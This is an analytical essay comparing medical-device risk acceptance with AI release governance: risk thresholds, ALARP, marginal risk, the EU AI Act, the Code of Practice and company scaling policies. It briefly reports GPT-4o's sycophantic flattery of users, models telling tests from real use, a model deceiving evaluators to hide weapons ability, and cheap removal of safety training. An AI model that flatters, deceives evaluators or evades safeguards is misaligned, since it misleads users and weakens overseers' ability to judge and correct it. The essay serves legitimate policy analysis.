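Suppose a company classes a harm as "serious" if it causes between 30 days and a year of illness, and accepts a serious harm only if it affects fewer than 10 patients in 10,000. These numbers are invented.

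| Harm | Patients per 10,000 | Days of illness each | Total days of illness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 12 | 40 | 480 | Unacceptable |
| Nerve damage | 8 | 300 | 2,400 | Acceptable |

The company would spend its effort on the infection, although the nerve damage causes five times as much illness. Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, a common pattern in medical devices. A finer grid would help, and so would multiplying probability by severity when the company has good estimates of both. ISO 14971 does not require a matrix.

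Because the manufacturer sets the criteria, it can also change the result without changing the device. If the company in the example raised its limit from 10 patients to 15, the infection would become acceptable too. The company could also list the infection as two risks with different causes, each affecting six patients, and both would pass. ISO's review of the overall residual risk should catch this split, but the same company carries out the review. Manufacturers don't usually publish their risk files, so few outsiders could notice either change.

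Even a perfect method would have failed for morcellators, since the number that went into it was wrong.

### Evidence after sale

Some errors become apparent only after many patients have used a device for years. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that had gone through premarket approval. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), 35 per cent of them later had a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. The devices' main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

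Most of the recalls had causes that existed before the device was sold, such as a design fault, but few features of a device or its evidence predicted whether it would be recalled. The design of the main trial was one exception. A third of the devices tested without any comparison group had a Class I recall, compared with 6 per cent of those tested against a group treated at the same time.

Serious recalls were also more common among devices for which FDA had required a study after approval (40 per cent, against 23 per cent for the rest). Reviewers may have had a fair idea of which devices were doubtful, or the studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Either explanation is mildly encouraging. Companies made between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and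 Recalls* (2026). A recall is a sign of failure but also a correction, so errors that never lead to one should worry regulators more.

Finding errors in a risk judgement takes studies, which are often late or missing. After metal-on-metal hip implants failed, the FDA told manufacturers to study patients' injuries and the levels of chromium and cobalt in their bodies, and recommended that the studies cover up to eight years after surgery. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes how slowly this went. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 157 heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, which found that companies had rarely tested the devices before or after marketing.

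Reports of individual injuries are a poor substitute. The FDA receives several hundred thousand a year, but it cannot calculate an injury rate from them, because many injuries go unreported and it often does not know how many people used the device. By September 2016 it had 285 reports of morcellators spreading cancer. Hospitals had sent fewer than 2 per cent of them, although the operations took place there.

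### A fast correction to an AI model

The developer of a general-purpose model can correct some errors much faster than a device company can. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can replace it for everyone within hours, without the surgery needed to replace an implanted device.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained over the weekend. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

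OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's tests failed to catch sycophancy in a new version of its model. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on a release, and it went with the favourable results. It thought one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial had much the same weakness, since it also measured whether people liked the answers.

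Five days is much better than 22 years, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach more people in those five days than an implant would in its whole time on the market.

The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because anyone could post a screenshot of a ridiculous compliment. Harm that builds up in private takes longer to find. A 16-year-old died after months of chats with ChatGPT about suicide, but the public did not learn about him until August, when his parents sued OpenAI.

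### Errors that are harder to find or undo

Researchers who study hidden sarcomas have tissue samples and more than a hundred published studies, and their estimates still differ tenfold. Anyone estimating the chance that a model will help somebody carry out a biological attack has no comparable record of past cases. A numerical limit on risk would not solve this, because checking whether a model met the limit would depend on the same uncertain estimate. The reporting problem with morcellators would probably recur too, because an attacker who gets clear instructions from a model has no reason to report it.

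People also discover abilities that a model had all along. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to an OpenAI model that was already available to the public. Its score on one set of problems rose from 18 per cent to 79 per cent without any retraining. A developer relying on the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do, and the same could happen with a dangerous ability.

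Because developers update models frequently, they may replace a version before researchers have measured how it affects people. A developer could save time by comparing each update only with the previous version, but small changes could then accumulate unnoticed, as they can for a 510(k) manufacturer. Running a fixed set of tests on every version, and comparing the results with those of both the first version and the previous one, would reduce that risk for whatever the tests cover.

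A developer that has published a model's weights can issue a better version but cannot make anyone use it. By contrast, a device company that recalls an implant has hospital records to help it find the patients. The developer also cannot count on the safeguards it trained into the model. *BadLlama* (2023) showed that the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 could be undone for less than $200 while the model kept its general abilities.

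Hosting does not make every release reversible either. Withdrawing a model does not erase the instructions it has already given someone, and its weights are in effect public once someone steals them. Users who have grown attached to a model may also press its developer to keep it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

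### When monitoring can replace evidence before release

FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring would make most sense for a general-purpose model when harm shows up quickly, somebody can trace it to the model, and the developer can stop it before much damage is done.

In the discussion of delay, 30 more days of testing an imaginary model cost up to $30 million. Suppose those tests would have found a fault that does $100,000 of harm a day. If the developer would notice and fix the fault within five days of release, it would do at most $500,000 of harm, so the developer should release the model and monitor it closely. If nobody noticed the fault for two years, it would do $73 million of harm, and testing first would have been the better choice.

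Suppose instead that the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the 30 days of testing would be worthwhile if they removed just 3 per cent of that risk. Monitoring might pick up early signs that the developer could act on, such as users asking suspicious questions. But if the first clear sign is the disaster itself, any correction would come too late to prevent it.

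Testing before release may also miss such dangers. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that users noticed within days, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. But these weaknesses in testing do not make monitoring any better at preventing a first disaster. If neither method can show that the risk is low, the fourth premise fails for that risk, even if the developer promises to monitor carefully.

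A company that intends to publish a model's weights could first host the model for several months, while it can still withdraw it, and publish only if it finds no serious problems. This trial period would work best for finding faults that appear in ordinary use. It would reveal less about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the company would have to test that itself before publishing.

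## Acceptance rules that do not depend on a stated benefit

A coloured contact lens can scratch or infect an eye as easily as a lens that corrects short sight, but it has no medical benefit to weigh against the injury. Under EU device law, it is therefore assessed by a rule that does not depend on benefit. A similar rule might suit general-purpose models, since nobody can add up their benefits across every use.

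A regulator could write an acceptance rule that does not depend on a stated benefit in several ways. It could set a maximum risk for each type of product, as the EU does for the lens, or a numerical limit on the probability of a particular harm. It could require developers to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far too much. It could also consider only the risk a new model adds to what people already face.

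### A maximum risk with no benefit counted

Annex XVI of the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers six groups of products with no medical purpose: contact lenses, implants that reshape the body, skin fillers, fat-removal equipment, lasers for treating skin or removing hair, and brain stimulators. According to the European Commission's *Manufacturers of devices without an intended medical purpose*, these products work like medical devices and carry similar risks.

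Under Section 9 of the regulation's Annex I, the manufacturer must show that these products, when used as intended, pose either no risk or "no more than the maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. The manufacturer does not have to show that benefits outweigh risks.

Suppose the maximum for a contact lens were two serious infections a year per 10,000 wearers, and a new lens caused four. If the lens corrected a rare eye condition that no other lens could, its manufacturer might still show that the benefit was worth the extra infections. But the manufacturer of a coloured lens could not justify the extra infections by showing that customers loved the colour.

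The regulation does not define the maximum. The Commission fills in some of the detail through common specifications. *MDR Annex XVI*, a guide by the consultancy QbD Group, defines these as technical or clinical requirements, other than a standard, that give companies a way to comply with the law. Coloured lenses must meet them before they can be sold in the EU, according to the UK's device regulator (MHRA, 2023). Under a European Commission draft (2022), regulators presume that a product that meets the specifications also meets the legal requirements they cover. The specifications set out a risk management process for all six product groups and list particular hazards and warnings for each. For the most part, they cover what a manufacturer should examine, and the manufacturer judges how many infections are too many.

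The rule's weak point is the word "acceptable". If a coloured lens really had no benefit, it is hard to see why anyone should accept even a one-in-a-million chance of blindness from it. Any reason for allowing the lens seems to depend on the pleasure of wearing it, which is not a benefit under the rule.

A regulator could take the limit on risk from the nearest medical product, whose risks somebody has already weighed against a benefit. A coloured lens would then have to be at least as safe as an ordinary corrective lens. This rule still relies on a judgement about the corrective lens's benefit, but nobody has to measure how much people enjoy changing their eye colour.

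General-purpose models have no medical counterpart from which a regulator could take a limit. The rule also still depends on an intended use, even though it doesn't require a benefit, because Section 9 judges a product under the conditions and for the purposes its manufacturer intends. The Commission also wrote specifications only for products it knew about, and left out lenses containing an antenna or a microchip because it had no information that anyone sold them in the EU. With AI, people often worry most about a product that nobody has released yet. A regulator could perhaps write separate specifications for hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, instead of for products, and apply them to any sufficiently capable model.

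### A fixed risk threshold

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. A threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing $1 billion of damage by more than one percentage point.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold is about harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or restrictions, is easier to test but leaves open why that level is too dangerous.

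They accept, however, that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base release decisions mainly on the estimates. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make those decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the risk thresholds.

An example with invented figures shows how a risk threshold can be used to set a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model causes a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people. If analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 200,000. Experts then judge what sort of help would raise it by that much. They might decide that correcting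 a novice's failed experiments would, but answering textbook questions would not. The company can then test whether its model can correct failed experiments.

Now suppose 200 groups are trying instead of 20. The permitted increase falls to one in two million, and a less capable model might exceed the limit. The model has not changed, so testing it again would not reveal the problem. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize capability thresholds because they often omit outside factors such as who the attackers are.

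Those figures also show the problem with risk thresholds. Nobody has a good estimate of how many groups would try or how often they would succeed, so the resulting risk estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Comparing it with a precise limit may make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

The best reply is that a company releasing a model has already assumed that the risk is low enough, whether or not it wrote down a number. Writing the number down lets others challenge the assumptions behind it. This seems a good argument for making companies publish their estimates, but it is a weaker one for treating an estimate as a pass mark.

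### Thresholds with a margin for error

Despite the uncertainty, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Its proposals cover eight kinds of risk, and most describe what a model can do or what it has caused rather than a probability of harm. The table lists some of these proposals.

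| Risk | Proposed threshold for intolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
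| Economic disruption | AI systems can displace so many workers, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups have no means to live |

Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase as greater than a detectable one, and suggest that a 10 per cent improvement on a single measure, such as accuracy, could be detectable without being significant. They also want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same answer, but this definition is probably too vague for that. Their example of how a company might add numbers uses *x* and *y* instead of actual values.

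Their advice on margins of safety is more concrete. For models whose weights a company plans to publish, they suggest setting the limit well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway. Some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because people can get round them. In Bengio and colleagues' report, the developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons relied on safeguards, so a threshold of this kind might have stopped some of their releases.

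Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to read a test result. Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise in novices' success at a laboratory task, and a study finds a rise of 6 points with a confidence interval from −1 to 13. The model passes if the company compares the average with the limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. When the interval includes the limit, as it does here, the company should run a larger study.

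For risks beyond the threshold, they think no benefit could justify withholding reasonable efforts to prevent the harm. Below it, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing benefits against risks, so their limit would supplement a benefit-risk determination rather than replace it. They do not want the industry to set the limit alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which 51 to 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or release immediately after a breach.

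### Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", divides risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable, whatever it would cost to avoid. A risk below the lower limit is small enough to accept without further action. Between the limits, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. For deaths in the UK nuclear industry, the middle band runs from one in a million to one in 10,000 per plant per year.

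The gross disproportion test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Under the court's reasoning, an employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose an AI developer could add two safeguards that would each prevent an expected $1 million of harm a year. Better automatic monitoring would cost $4 million a year, and paying people to read every conversation would cost $500 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject both. If a cost were "grossly" disproportionate only when it exceeded ten times the harm prevented, the developer would have to add the monitoring but not the human readers. If the model's risk were above the upper limit, the developer would have to reduce it or withdraw the model, regardless of cost.

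ALARP has an advantage over a fixed threshold here, because a developer that is already under the limit still has to look for improvements.

Even these rules tend to require an estimate of benefit, because a filter's drawbacks include the useful answers it blocks. When the only precaution left is to withhold the model, the estimate has to cover everything its users would lose, and nobody can add all of that up.

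A defender of ALARP can argue that most decisions concern one safeguard at a time. The developer then needs to estimate only the benefit that safeguard would remove, much as it would if it matched benefits to risks instead of pooling them. The upper limit determines whether to withhold the model, and no benefit can justify exceeding it. I think this argument mostly works, but somebody has to set the upper limit and check whether the model exceeds it, which requires the same unreliable estimates as any other risk threshold.

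It is also hard to know how much harm a safeguard prevents. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. A filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a developer's own tests may stop far fewer once determined people try to get past it. The developer would have overestimated the benefit of what it spent on the filter. Nuclear engineers can often point to practices that have worked for decades, but AI developers have few of those.

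### Comparing a model with what already exists

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and competing models already make possible. Proponents of judging models this way argue that withholding a model protects nobody if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine. Under a related principle in European transport regulation, called GAMAB from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must pose no more risk than the state of the art.

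Koessler and colleagues consider marginal risk the better measure when AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, but not when it creates a new one, such as AI escaping human control. They want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Competitors' models are particularly hard to use as a baseline because they keep changing.

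Suppose three developers, A, B and C, take turns releasing models. Before the first release there are 100 serious cyberattacks a year. Each developer follows a rule that its model may lead to at most 10 per cent more attacks than already occur with the latest rival model.

| Release | Developer | Compared with | Attacks a year | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No model | 110 | 10% |
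| 2 | B | A's model | 121 | 21% |
| 3 | C | B's model | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | A | C's model | 146 | 46% |
| 5 | B | A's second model | 161 | 61% |
| 6 | C | B's second model | 177 | 77% |
| 7 | A | C's second model | 195 | 95% |
| 8 | B | A's third model | 214 | 114% |

Every release complies with the rule, but attacks have more than doubled by the eighth, which would take 14 months if the developers released a model every two months. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A chain of 510(k) devices has much the same problem when each device is slightly riskier than its predicate.

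Developers can make the problem worse by counting models that rivals have not yet released. Suppose two developers have each built a model whose release would lead to 50 more attacks a year, and releasing both would cause no more attacks than releasing one. Each developer reasons that the other will release anyway, so its own model adds no risk. Both release their models, and there are 50 more attacks a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that this way of counting could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

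Raman and colleagues object most strongly to comparing open-weight models with each other. Nobody can recall published weights, so a dangerous open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently. They describe using this comparison to decide whether to release open-weight models as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

One way to stop the drift is to fix the baseline at a date. If every developer had to compare its model with the tools available before the first release, B's first model would fail, because it would bring the total to 121 attacks, above the limit of 110. But A would have used up the whole allowance simply by going first, and B could fairly complain. A regulator could divide the allowance among developers, though it would then be managing a risk threshold for the whole industry.

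### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must look for risks from both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9(5) then requires measures to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

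Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act closely resembles ISO 14971, including its split between individual and overall risk. But it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or require the provider to weigh risk against benefit. It still depends on an intended purpose. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can find out who will use it, whom it might treat unfairly and how employers might misuse it. The developer of the general-purpose model behind that software can't do this for every product that might be built on the model.

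Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The main one on risk is the draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). CEN-CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026 and listed 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like ISO 14971, does not set an acceptable level.

The draft widens the meaning of harm to include interference with fundamental rights. Reading a person's private data without consent interferes with her privacy even if she suffers no damage and never finds out. Such interference is hard to put on the same scale as an injury, and the draft has a separate annex on setting criteria for these cases. The draft defines acceptable risk as risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Van Lier and colleagues would presumably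 object to this definition.

*AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. By October 2026, one of the standards had appeared, on quality management.

| Date | What applies |
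|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 9 and the other high-risk rules, for listed purposes such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also be disappointed, because postponing the deadline does not define acceptable risk.

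### How the Code of Practice decides whether a model may proceed

Article 9 applies to a general-purpose model only indirectly, when somebody builds the model into a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable models, termed models "with systemic risk" in the Act, to assess and mitigate risks that could spread widely through the EU. It does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable.

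That requirement comes from the *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the law. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models by October 2026 and was pointing companies to the Code.

Commitment 4 of the Code covers risk acceptance and requires signatories to first divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers. A company must define the tiers by what a model can do, but it may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

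The company then has to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify its criteria by explaining why meeting them would make the risk acceptable. In this respect, the company must do more than ISO requires of a device manufacturer, which has to apply its criteria but not justify them.

When the company applies its criteria, it has to leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can help novices complete 60 per cent of the steps in making a pathogen, and its tests put the figure at 40 per cent. If better prompting could add 15 points and the company's past tests have come out about 10 points too low, the true figure might be 65 per cent. The company should then treat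 the model as over the limit.

Even that margin might be too small, since the single added sentence in Kojima and colleagues' experiment made a difference of much more than 15 points.

The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it has to act before proceeding. It can hold back, restrict or withdraw the model and add safeguards. It then assesses the risks again. Because the rule covers development and use as well as sale, a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

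Commitment 4 contains no instruction to count benefits when setting these criteria, nor does it rule out ALARP or marginal risk as part of a company's reasoning. The Code uses a marginal comparison elsewhere. It exempts a company from the commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. That is sensible, since a thief would have no reason to steal such a model, but the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a stronger one for download.

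Companies still set their own tiers and margins. One could set the limit in the pathogen example at 60 per cent and another at 80. Each company must give its full safety framework and a report on each model before release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it does not need the office's approval to release a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model and to recall it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

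### What remains unsettled

Many developers' practices still fall short of the Code. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply capability thresholds in different ways and often leave out the safety margin. As a result, outsiders can't easily compare companies' decisions or even tell what risk each considers acceptable.

There is also no agreed way to judge overall risk. The Code requires companies to do it, but their frameworks mostly deal with one risk at a time. Adding the risks up would require a common scale for deaths, financial losses and discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. I think it should, at least for catastrophes, because a low risk of cyberattacks would not reduce the harm from a pandemic.

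The risks can also affect one another. A model that can deceive its evaluators may hide its ability to help with weapons, so a company that scores the two risks separately could wrongly accept both.

Some researchers and governments want companies to justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific setting. Engineers in several older industries already write them. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits a technology that changes as quickly as AI, because a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may make people overconfident. A company must also describe the setting, which it can do for a model that runs inside a single hospital, but for a public chatbot it would have to argue that the model is safe nearly everywhere.

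## How AI companies decide to release a model

Anthropic's release policy is the closest of any AI company's to FDA's benefit-risk determination, because it now includes a judgement on whether benefits justify the risks. OpenAI uses a narrower test of whether its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It applied this test in September 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

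### Four companies' policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has published a Frontier AI Framework. All four policies deal only with the most severe harms, so wrong advice about one person's insulin dose would fall outside them.

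The table describes Google DeepMind's policy as of September 2025 and Meta's as of February 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What risk does the company judge? | Catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI or automated research | Severe harm from biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or self-improving AI | Severe harm from models that reach "critical capability levels" | Catastrophe from cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons |
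| Does benefit count? | Yes, in a risk-benefit determination | Not in the rule for accepting risk | No separate test | Yes, in general terms |
| What is the comparison? | Both the absolute risk and the risk added to that from other developers | Capability thresholds, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Capability thresholds | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
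| Who decides? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body that reviews a safety case | Senior decision-makers |
| What does the company publish? | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a system card for each model | A system card for each major model | Model cards and reports on safety tests | Model cards |

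A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

The risks a company chooses to consider matter as much as its rule for accepting them. OpenAI delayed Astra over the risk of cyberattacks, which Anthropic does not include among its main catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd, although he understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and restricts access to them, but outside the process that weighs risk against benefit.

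The people who decide whether to release a model nearly always work for the company that will earn money from the release. For a high-risk medical device, the FDA then makes its own judgement.

### Why Anthropic gave up a fixed standard

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that it needed no others. Neither condition took the model's benefits into account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the safeguards were supposed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time.

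Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, mainly because of a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do (Anthropic, 2026). The world's risk from AI depends on every leading developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concludes that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, though it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

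Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much the careful company reduces its rivals' risk. Suppose five developers each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 5 per cent. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 per cent. It would rise above 5 per cent only if the company's departure pushed the risk from each of the other four above about 1.25 per cent. Anthropic would therefore have to reduce its rivals' risk by at least a fifth, through its research, its example or its influence on governments. An effect that large is possible, but nobody has measured it.

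Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On biological weapons, for example, it promises not to weaken its existing protections. It recommends that every leading developer present a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet many of its recommendations but will not promise to do so if other developers do not.

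Anthropic will return to the old standard only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is consistent with the collective action argument, because a company with a long lead can pause without losing its lead to a less careful one. However, clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models will usually be hard to get.

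### Who has to approve a marginal risk argument

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which discuss all of its released models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company must explain whether the risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". It doesn't have to write a new report for each release, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must analyse that model separately.

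The policy contains no list of the benefits that count, no method for measuring them and no rule for how large they have to be. FDA has no formula either, but its reviewers work from a list of factors and require evidence for each benefit.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Normally they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

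Anthropic's policy sets stricter rules when the company relies on marginal risk, the argument that its own models matter less given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. If the industry's absolute risk is high and marginal risk is any part of Anthropic's justification, the company must describe its competitors' models and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

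This is a useful check, because almost any company can argue at almost any time that somebody else would do it anyway. But the check applies only if someone classifies the argument's role as "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, and also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so the officer may decide whether approval is needed.

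Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic must get one if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the trust did not request one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

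In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi mainly criticizes Anthropic for breaking its word when it rewrote the policy. He argues that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He also expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. Medical device manufacturers set their criteria in advance largely to prevent such changes.

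The old policy identified a point at which Anthropic had to stop, and outsiders could check whether it had. Under the new one, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances, and outsiders can mostly only judge its explanation for not doing so. Anthropic could reply, with some justification, that a promise to stop whatever competitors do is worth little if the company would abandon it the first time it became expensive, and that it is more honest to say so beforehand. But the change still makes the company's conduct harder for outsiders to check.

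### The benefits in Anthropic's Risk Reports

The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Of its more than 100 pages, about four discuss benefits, including two sentences that state the determination that the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic rated three of the four risks it assessed "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. The fourth risk was that people with moderate resources could use its models to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic rated this risk low, but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

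Anthropic does three kinds of potentially beneficial work. It puts extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as biology and education. It develops safety practices that other companies can copy. It also informs governments and the public about what AI can do and how it might go wrong. Examples include discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for non-profit organisations, published methods for testing models, and support for a Californian law on AI safety.

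In one of the few measurements, more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections between Claude and scientific databases in the previous 28 days. Like the number of implants a company has sold, this count is evidence of use, but it does not show how many of the scientists discovered anything they would otherwise have missed.

Anthropic also counted only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole. This mostly excludes help with homework, since a student could get it from another company's model. This approach avoids adding up thousands of uses and is stricter than counting every satisfied user in a model's favour. It also handles the question of who benefits fairly well, because a safer AI industry would help people who never use Claude.

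But these are benefits of the company more than of the model. If the maker of an arthritis implant argued this way, it would ask FDA to approve the implant because the income would let it train surgeons and advise lawmakers, which might be true even if the implant did nothing for arthritis. Since the argument is about the company, it would support almost any release that kept Anthropic competitive, as long as the risk stayed low.

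Anthropic seems aware that the analysis is thin, and twice says that the section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. Spending less effort on it while risks are low is reasonable, since a small benefit can justify a very small risk, but it makes the release decision depend heavily on the risk ratings.

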